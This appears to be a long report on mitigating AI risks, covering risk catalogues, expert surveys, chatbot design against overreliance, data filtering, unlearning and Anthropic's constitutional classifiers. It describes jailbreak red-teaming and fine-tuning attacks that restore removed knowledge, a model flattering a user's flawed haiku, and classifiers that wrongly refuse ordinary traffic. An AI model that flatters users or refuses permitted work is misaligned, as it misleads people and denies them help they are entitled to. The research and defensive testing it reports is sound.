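| Example | A false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment |

Based on this description, a designer could, for example, discourage long answers to open-ended questions. NIST also suggests that organisations update the checks they make before buying a generative AI system. A law firm could follow this advice by asking each supplier how often its tool invents legal decisions and how the supplier measured that.

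The profile covers only risks for which NIST saw empirical evidence in mid-2024 and leaves out more speculative ones. The working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents, and the suggested actions mostly deal with these subjects. Since NIST supplies almost a quarter of MIT's entries, the group's focus probably helps explain why governance and testing are so prominent in MIT's totals.

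*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) links measures to the sources of risk in general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. These links are useful for the tracing step of a mitigation map. One source can lead to several harms, so one measure may belong on several maps. The researchers wrote the catalogue for people who draft standards, kept it independent of any particular law, and put it in the public domain so anyone can copy from it.

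One of their measures is to train a model so that altering it for malicious use is too expensive. This could matter for open-weight models, which developers can no longer control after release. But it is one of the 16 entries that Saeri and colleagues could not classify, so a team that browses only the named subcategories would miss it. A keyword search of the full list is therefore also worthwhile.

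A link between a risk and a measure still shows only what the measure is for. The Unified Control Framework, another of the 13 documents, links the risk of an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human values to a control called "implement AI alignment validation system". A company cannot learn from that link how to build such a system or whether one would catch the problem.

### What experts think would work

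Researchers often ask experts when measurements are missing. In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts which measures would be effective against four systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society as a whole, and whether the measures were technically feasible. Their paper, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, is also one of MIT's sources.

Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62% to 87% for pre-release independent audits. At least 91% of the experts considered the measures technically feasible.

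These percentages show how many experts agree, not how much harm a measure would prevent. Nearly all the experts could be right that incident reporting helps, even if it prevents only a few incidents a year. All three leading measures work by producing information, so, like red teaming, they reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results.

Researchers could measure the effect of incident reporting by comparing how often known failures recur at companies that share reports and companies that don't. But companies that volunteer to share may already be more careful, which would make reporting look more effective than it is. The comparison would be fairer if a law required some companies to share reports a year before others.

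The answers also depend on what the experts are asked to judge. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They placed mandatory audits among the least promising, which seems to contradict the high rating for audits in 2024.

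The two results are compatible because the US experts were judging whether a legal measure was a desirable and feasible way to influence developers. They thought broad federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. An audit can be a good way to find faults and still be hard to require by law. A map of mitigations should therefore list "independent audit" and "law requiring independent audits" in separate rows, with separate evidence for each.

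A narrower question can produce a more useful answer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, the experts' estimates fell almost back to the original level when they assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. These estimates are opinions, but they concern named measures and give the expected size of the effect.

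The largest of these surveys is less specific about remedies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. On average, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks, assuming no new measures against AI risks.

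The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as practical, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. In that scenario, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently believe that mitigation helps but that moderate efforts will not be enough. Because they judged a general package, a company cannot use their answers to choose between individual measures.

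Surveys can also help clarify who should act. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) covers the points at which an AI system should face closer scrutiny, stronger safeguards or a pause in development. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set these thresholds alone.

### From a catalogue to a map

The catalogues suggest several new rows for the map of invented citations, but they give no measured effect on this risk for any of them. The law firm would therefore have to determine whether each is worth its cost.

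| Candidate | Where the idea comes from | Place on the map | What the firm needs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on suppliers | NIST | Operations, before the draft | Whether the supplier's tests resemble the firm's own questions |
| Suspending the tool after a serious error | Popchanovska and colleagues, Air Canada case | Operations, after filing | Whether lawyers would switch to a general chatbot, which might be worse |
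| Course on generative AI after a sanction | Popchanovska and colleagues, Texas case | Public policy, after filing | Whether lawyers who attend make fewer errors afterwards |
| Sharing reports of invented decisions with other firms | Saeri and colleagues, incident reporting | Operations, after filing | Whether firms would report honestly, and how to protect clients' names |

The firm should also check that an entry is still current. In early 2026, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* described the database as "living", but the database still contained the same 831 measures from 13 documents. One of those documents is the 2024 edition of an index that grades AI companies on safety. By the time of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if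 their models approached agreed danger limits. MIT's catalogue still lists rules for pausing as a type of mitigation. A deployer that relies on its supplier to follow such a rule needs to read the supplier's current policy and have its own plan in case that policy changes.

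## Product design

Designers can change a lot about a chatbot without retraining the model behind it. They decide what the product is for and who may use it. They set its defaults, write its standing instructions and give it a name and a voice. They also choose whether it shows sources or expresses doubt, when it makes users pause, and how users can report a problem.

Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system as if it were right, is a good test of these choices. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made this mistake. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product teams, attributes the harm to design as much as to the model, because an answer may look authoritative, the disclaimer may be easy to miss, and nothing may prompt the user to check. Designers mostly work on keeping users from accepting wrong answers, rather than on making wrong answers less frequent.

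### Microsoft's four-part scheme

Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, divides a generative AI product into four parts, which it calls "layers", and lists mitigations for each. One layer can contain several safeguards. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to a hypothetical clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines.

| Part | What it covers | A choice for the clinic |
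|---|---|---|
| Model | Picking a suitable model, or training it further on the company's own data | Use a simple model if the product only has to sort messages |
| Safety system | Content filters and abuse detection on the platform | Set how severe a message must be before the filter blocks it |
| System message and grounding | Standing instructions, and trusted documents added to the user's question | Tell the model to answer only from approved medicine leaflets |
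| User experience | The screen, the inputs it accepts, and the documentation | Show the leaflet beside the answer, with a button to call a pharmacist |

A system message is text that the deployer writes and the model receives along with the user's question. Grounding supplies the model with relevant documents, for example through retrieval. Most product design happens in these two parts, though designers also help choose the model.

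Some parts of a product's design control the outcome more firmly than others. An instruction to discuss only medicines makes other answers rarer, but the model may not always follow it. A menu of ten approved questions rules out other requests, but a patient with a different question can't get an answer.

### Purpose, audience and defaults

A product with a narrow purpose gives people fewer chances to rely on a wrong answer. If a clinic's chatbot only finds the right leaflet, it cannot invent a dose. But a patient with an unusual question may then turn to a general chatbot, which the clinic does not control.

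The intended audience also affects a model's answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions written from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of responses to caregivers and patients, but only 66% of responses to clinicians. The lower rate is reasonable if the user is a clinician. It could become a problem if a clinic builds a tool for doctors, states in the system message that the users are doctors, and later opens the same tool to patients. Staff logins or age checks can help limit a product to its intended users.

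Default settings affect everyone who doesn't change them, so the default voice of a voice assistant matters. Similarly, a clinic could show a leaflet by default and let patients hide it, so that they can benefit from it without having to know about the setting.

### Expressing uncertainty

When a chatbot's answer expresses uncertainty, the user has a reason to check it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this idea on 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but…").

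People who saw the AI's answers without hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and answered 64% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 75% and raised accuracy to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without AI answered 74% correctly, about the same as the first-person group, partly because they weren't shown any wrong answers. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw its answers without hedges.

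The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% when the answer was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the answer was right. A product that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong could therefore do better than this experiment suggests, but hedging on every answer would not help users decide which ones to check.

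The wording of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% when it began "I am sure it's".

Colours may convey confidence less precisely than words. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, some of whom saw AI search results with confident passages highlighted in green and doubtful ones in orange. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share the result whether the AI's confidence was high or low. They did not measure whether people reached the right answer, so their result is compatible with the benefit of hedging, but it suggests that confidence signals can make people doubt good information.

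### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help users spot a model's mistakes, and a source should let them check its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, and varied whether its answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links.

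| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

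The best design depends on how accurate the model is. If a tool were right 90% of the time and people responded to it as they did in this experiment, they would reach the right answer 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both sources and explanations. But adding explanations would also lead them to accept more of the tool's mistakes. The combination is the better choice for a trivia game, but sources alone may be safer for questions about medicines, where a wrong dose can be far worse than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

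Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links that tended to be accurate, so a wrong answer often conflicted with its own sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Li and Aral found that references increased trust just as much when they were invalid or invented. A product should therefore check that each link works and supports the answer before showing it.

Contradictions in an explanation can also help users notice that an answer is wrong. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the answers contained such contradictions, but the result suggests that a product could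 usefully point them out.

Showing users more evidence does not always change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about academic research to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly, possibly because learning the interface took effort they needed for the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes earlier research with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. A clinic's chatbot, for example, should therefore open a leaflet at the relevant sentence rather than link to a 12-page document.

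### Friction before risky actions

Designers can also slow users down with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before they continue, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog*, such steps have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, none of three such steps reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

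The choice of question can matter more than the number of questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds brought no extra benefit and may have made matters worse.

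Friction makes most sense just before an action that is hard to undo. For example, before a clinic's chatbot sends a request for more medicine, it could ask the patient to type in the dose printed on the packet. The typed dose is information from outside the model, whereas a patient may tick a box marked "I have checked this" without checking.

A gentler option, which does not interrupt the user, is to change how the product introduces the AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied on an AI less when researchers presented it as having values. But lower reliance helps only if people reject more bad suggestions than good ones.

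### Human-like design and dependence

Designers can make a chatbot seem more or less human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) used a human photo or a picture of a computer, a human name or "bot#156", and friendly or technical language. The usual worry is that human-like cues make people trust the product too much.

The evidence for that worry is mixed. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested chatbots on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a local first name, varied its response speed, used informal language and showed warmth. Users rated it about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version. The human-like version often increased engagement, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

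In a related study by the same researchers, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% mentioned response speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A company that replaces a human face with a robot icon may therefore leave the strongest cues in place. The conversations were brief and avoided sensitive topics, so the study cannot show what happens when somebody confides in a chatbot for months.

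Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

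None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The first version of the paper, which Fang and colleagues released in March 2025, reported effects of voice and topic, but the revised analysis replaces those claims. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

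The trial offers little support for treating a less engaging voice as a safeguard. The amount of use is worth monitoring, and reminders to take a break are a plausible remedy, but a company would have to give them to some users and not others to learn whether they help. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests another option, which is to show people a summary of their own use. People often did not realise how much they relied on language models for subjective personal questions, and the pattern surprised them. A summary could help them notice it and change it if they wanted to.

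### Disclaimers and warning fatigue

Disclaimers are among the easiest safeguards to add, but they have almost disappeared from many models' medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and checked the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a qualified professional. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

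The starting point is uncertain because only one model represents 2022. The researchers also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and such advice is much more common. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 85% of 35,055 responses recommended a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer. The 11% does not show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because the paper covered only mental health and used a different method. For a patient, "ask a pharmacist before you take these together" is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor", because it gives the patient something to do.

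It is unclear how much protection users lost when the disclaimers disappeared. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, at the end in bold, or not at all. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The study is small, and its measure is flawed because people gave an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

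A warning can also fail because users already know the information it contains. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI, others saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Nearly 98% of the first group remembered the label, but 98% of the control group also knew they had talked to an AI. Fewer people (79%) remembered the persuasion notice, but it reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect, so a warning that contains new information can be more useful even if fewer people remember it.

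Repetition weakens warnings further. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that adds warnings to ChatGPT and Claude, cites research showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security alerts. It recommends concentrating on serious concerns, avoiding duplicates and letting users control how often warnings appear. Longer trials are needed to establish whether this keeps people's attention once the tool is no longer new. The clinic could start by showing a warning only when a question involves a dose, a child or a combination of medicines.

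### Products built on another company's model

A product built on another company's model can change its behaviour with each new version of the model. Sharma and colleagues asked successive versions of GPT-4o to interpret mammograms, using the API, the interface through which other companies build products on the model. Disclaimers appeared in 11.7% of answers from the May 2024 version, 1.7% from the August version and none from the November version. A company that relied on the model to supply the disclaimer could have lost it within six months without changing its own code.

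The clinic can put essential warnings in its own interface, where a model update cannot remove them. Fixed text is the same for every answer, so the clinic might add rules that show specific warnings for specific medicines. It should also keep a set of test questions and rerun them after each update. None of this lets the clinic see why the model changed. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the decline either, because developers do not publish how these safety features work.

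### Commercial pressure

A safer design can make a product less attractive. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges improved accuracy but reduced people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges caused no such drop, but they did less for accuracy. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, users found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would pick the weaker safeguard in both cases.

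Companies also compete for users' time, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most of them at Google, cite this competition as a reason for building human-like chatbots. Extra friction makes it harder to win that time. The developers interviewed at IBM described similar conflicts between mitigation and business priorities.

A company can make safety a condition of release instead of one factor among many. Under Microsoft's scoring system for responsible AI, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails, whatever its other scores. Such a rule depends on the company's willingness to delay a release, but it prevents a popular feature from making up for a dangerous one.

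### The case for starting with design

Despite these limits, design changes are worth trying early. A deployer can rewrite a system message or move a link without waiting for a new model, and can reverse the change if it goes badly. It can also show two versions to different users and compare the results.

Such tests can be fairly cheap. Kim and colleagues collected 656 responses for their 2024 experiment in two weeks and paid $5 for each, about $3,300 in total. Payments to participants in the 2025 experiment came to about $1,200. These figures leave out researchers' time and platform fees, but they are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Microsoft recommends testing with a product's actual users, because measures against overreliance can backfire.

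Choosing what to measure is harder. Clicks, satisfaction and trust are easy to record, but a team needs to know how often people accept the chatbot's wrong answers and reject its right ones. The clinic could give volunteers 20 questions with known answers, plant mistakes in some of the chatbot's replies, and count both kinds of error. It would need to tell the volunteers beforehand that some answers might be wrong, and show them the corrections afterwards.

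Microsoft recommends that problem reports offer users specific options, such as "Output wasn't factual" and "No sources provided", instead of a general request for feedback. But a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it, so a low number of reports may mean either that the chatbot is accurate or that its mistakes are convincing.

Users' behaviour can provide some of the missing evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a model that gave them plausible but false information. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the first step of understanding the task. A company could look for similar patterns in its own product, but for medical conversations it would first have to decide how much of a patient's activity it has the right to record.

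## Technical research on data, models and filters

Product designers mostly work with an existing model, while developers can change the information it contains, how it responds and which filters surround it. Suppose one user asks a general chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and another asks for a message insulting a neighbour's ethnic group. The replies depend partly on software that screens each request as it arrives, and partly on decisions the developer made months earlier, beginning with the choice of training data.

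### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes documents on unwanted subjects before pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. A model acquires most of its knowledge during this stage, so if the text contains no detailed virology, the model should be of little help to the first user, however the user phrases the question.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

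1. Software searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, read the remaining documents and estimated whether each belonged to the unwanted subject.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection. For a third, they used the classifier to filter data in the last part of training, which kept more of the harmless biology text.

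In the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing randomly among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each answer to the model separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

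The researchers next tried to teach the models the missing biology through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, because the public dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

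The filtered models could still use information they were given. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were also given the relevant summary. A filtered chatbot with web access might therefore still help the first user by finding and explaining a paper, although a user who can search the web could also find the paper alone. A company can also give vetted scientists the model with a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

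The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one filter from that year caught 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word such as "virus" can refer to a disease or to software.

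One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but leading models are far larger and may learn more from the few passages a filter misses.

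Some developers still filter only for broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and others could misuse safety techniques, raises the political objection that the same filters can suppress any information somebody dislikes. If a filtered dataset is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

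### Why filtering works better on complex capabilities

Filtering would probably do much less about the second request. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, cites emerging evidence that filtering prevents complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, better than simple behaviour, such as offensive text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because help with a virus requires precise facts that only a small share of documents contain, while abuse requires hardly any special knowledge. A model trained on text without slurs can still combine the names of ethnic groups with unkind adjectives. No filter could remove all those words and leave a useful model.

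A model that has seen little abuse may be worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford got a different result with medical data. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more questions on other subjects. They think the model only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar, which is easier than telling an abusive use of common words from an innocent one.

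This explanation is still a hypothesis, and "complex" and "simple" describe the boundary only roughly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for some niche scientific topics, which are also complex. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Computer hacking is complex too, but the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists which types of capability filtering can prevent as an open question. A developer should therefore test a filter on the harm it is meant to reduce.

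### Training on human or AI feedback

After pretraining, developers teach the model how to respond. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. For the second request, raters might give a low rating to an insulting message and a high one to an offer to help settle the dispute with the neighbour. Another model can do some of the rating by comparing answers with written rules.

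Training on human ratings changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its knowledge in place. It is useful against abuse, where the problem is the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous fact. But the ratings contain people's mistakes and biases, and people often like answers that agree with them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model praises it without mentioning the error. In a medical chatbot, the same habit could lead the model to agree with a patient's wrong guess about a dose.

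Raters also disagree about what a good answer is, for instance when a family asks about euthanasia. Developers can train the model to decline such questions, to follow the majority view or to adapt to each user, but none of these will satisfy everyone.

Safety training may not carry over to situations unlike its examples. Chatbots are more likely to cause harm in languages that are rare in their training data, so a safeguard that works in English may protect Swahili speakers less well. Developers try to close such gaps with adversarial training, in which they collect requests that made the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. This makes misuse harder, but attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

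### Safe partial answers instead of refusals

For a long time, developers trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. That choice depends on guessing the user's intention, which is often unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for technical details on igniting a material common in fireworks. The user could be a professional preparing a display or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's o3 gave full details when the request was worded neutrally and refused when the same request was worded suspiciously.

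The OpenAI researchers therefore trained models to judge the answer instead of the user. A model can answer fully, give general information without usable instructions, or refuse and suggest something safer. During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suggesting a safe alternative counts as helpful. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works for the fireworks question.

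| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal with safety standards and advice to work under a licensed professional | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General advice with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The model learns to prefer the third answer to the second. The last row shows a possible weakness, because a very helpful answer that breaks the rules slightly can receive a higher reward than a fully safe one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

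Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5, which uses the new method. In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer when the user's intention was unclear and kept safety about the same for openly malicious requests. Overall, the remaining unsafe answers were less severe, and the safe ones were more helpful. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and another AI model produced most of the scores, so an independent test would be valuable.

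This approach suits the virus question fairly well. The chatbot could explain in general terms how public health agencies limit outbreaks and leave out laboratory methods. The approach works less well for the user who wants an insult, since a milder insult is still abuse, but the chatbot can suggest a civil way to complain. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim but does not retrain the model. It adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, so that the model still refuses but adds an explanation and an alternative.

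### Removing knowledge after training

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after pretraining, when starting again would be very expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the ability from the finished model. The developer supplies one set of texts on the subject to forget and another on subjects to keep. In one widely used method, further training pushes the model's internal response to the first set towards random values and keeps its response to the second set stable.

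After unlearning, a model performs badly on the unwanted subject but often retains the knowledge. A small amount of fine-tuning can bring it back, even when the fine-tuning isn't malicious. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopaedia text and found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, quickly lost its effect. Models trained on filtered data showed no change in their scores on dangerous biology. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning.

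Unlearning can still be useful alongside filtering. Filtering alone did not prevent O'Brien and colleagues' models from using dangerous information supplied with the question, but adding circuit breaking made this harder. No combination they tried withstood every attack. Unlearning can also damage related abilities, so a model that forgets dangerous virology might become worse at explaining vaccines.

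O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to correct than missing ones. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

More recent methods remove unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that trained the model to perform worse on medical text. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as one trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes methods that steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. Some of these methods worked even when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for an ordinary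 filter to work.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Developers can also filter requests with an input classifier and answers with an output classifier. Either classifier can block the exchange, even if the model itself doesn't detect the danger.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a system for Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and software translated and rephrased them to add variety. The classifiers learned from these examples, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new data. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm after every token and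 can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

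The second version was practical to use. It blocked over 95% of automated attack attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The long human test covered only the first version, so it does not show how well the second would perform in a similar test.

Human testers later found serious weaknesses in the 2025 design, including a few universal ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a new system that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. It works in two steps:

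1. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, gives every exchange a score.
2. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

About 5.5% of exchanges reach the second step. The probe reuses calculations that the model has already made, so it adds almost no computation. In an example with an open-weight model, it needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate classifier.

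| System | Protection found in tests | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | Too high for practical use |
| 2025 practical version | Over 95% of automated attempts blocked | 0.38 percentage points more | 23.7% more |
| 2026 system | One serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% | 3.5% of the extra cost of the earlier design |

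If the earlier design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the 2026 system would add less than 1%. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is harder to interpret. The earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Some of these refusals were also presumably correct.

Cunningham and colleagues count serious weaknesses per thousand attempts and do not report a block rate comparable to the 95%. The new system's rate of serious weaknesses was almost three quarters lower than the earlier design's, but this estimate is rough because only one weakness was found in the new system. Both papers come from Anthropic, although outside testers took part.

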